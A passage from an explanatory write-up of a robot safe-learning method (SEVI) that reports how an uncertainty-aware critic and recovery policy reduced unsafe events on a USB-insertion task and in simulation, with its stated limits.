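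Shithil and Liu tested whether the critic's uncertainty falls as it gets more training data. They trained it on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 runs from one region where the USB task tends to fail, and tested it on 50 other runs. The uncertainty fell each time they added data, which supports the estimate within a region that has at least a few recordings. When they added distracting objects and moved the cables, the critic classified runs as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for an ensemble, but it missed 43% of the unsafe runs.

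Each method then trained on the real robot in three sessions of three hours. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per session and the success rate of the final policy.

| Method | Unsafe events | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery by an SQRL-style critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, predicted risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

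SEVI, its risk-only version and the SQRL-style critic all used the same recovery policy, and the evidential critic on its own was hardly better than the ordinary one, so the gain comes mostly from the uncertainty check. Success also rose, so the robot did not become safer by doing less. With only three sessions per method, the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap between 32 and 15 is large compared with the standard deviation between sessions, which was 4 to 5 events.

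The effect was smaller in simulation. Adding uncertainty to the risk-only version reduced unsafe events from 234 to 154 when the arm had to pull a block from a stack, and from 360 to 310 when it had to fit a nut onto a peg. Across the three tasks, reacting only to uncertainty led to more unsafe events than reacting only to risk. Uncertainty is therefore useful here as an additional trigger, but it is a poor substitute for a learned estimate of risk.

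Shithil and Liu state that SEVI offers no formal guarantee of zero violations, because the critic and the recovery policy both come from limited data. On the USB task, 15 events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes. That rate may be acceptable when only a plug and a spare motherboard are at risk, but not for a robot that works beside people.

SEVI also solves only part of the original problem. The robot keeps improving its task policy as it works, but the critic and the recovery policy, both trained on earlier recordings, stay fixed, as do the two thresholds. An action that initially triggers the recovery policy for lack of evidence will therefore keep triggering it, even if the robot has since gathered data that could show the action is safe.
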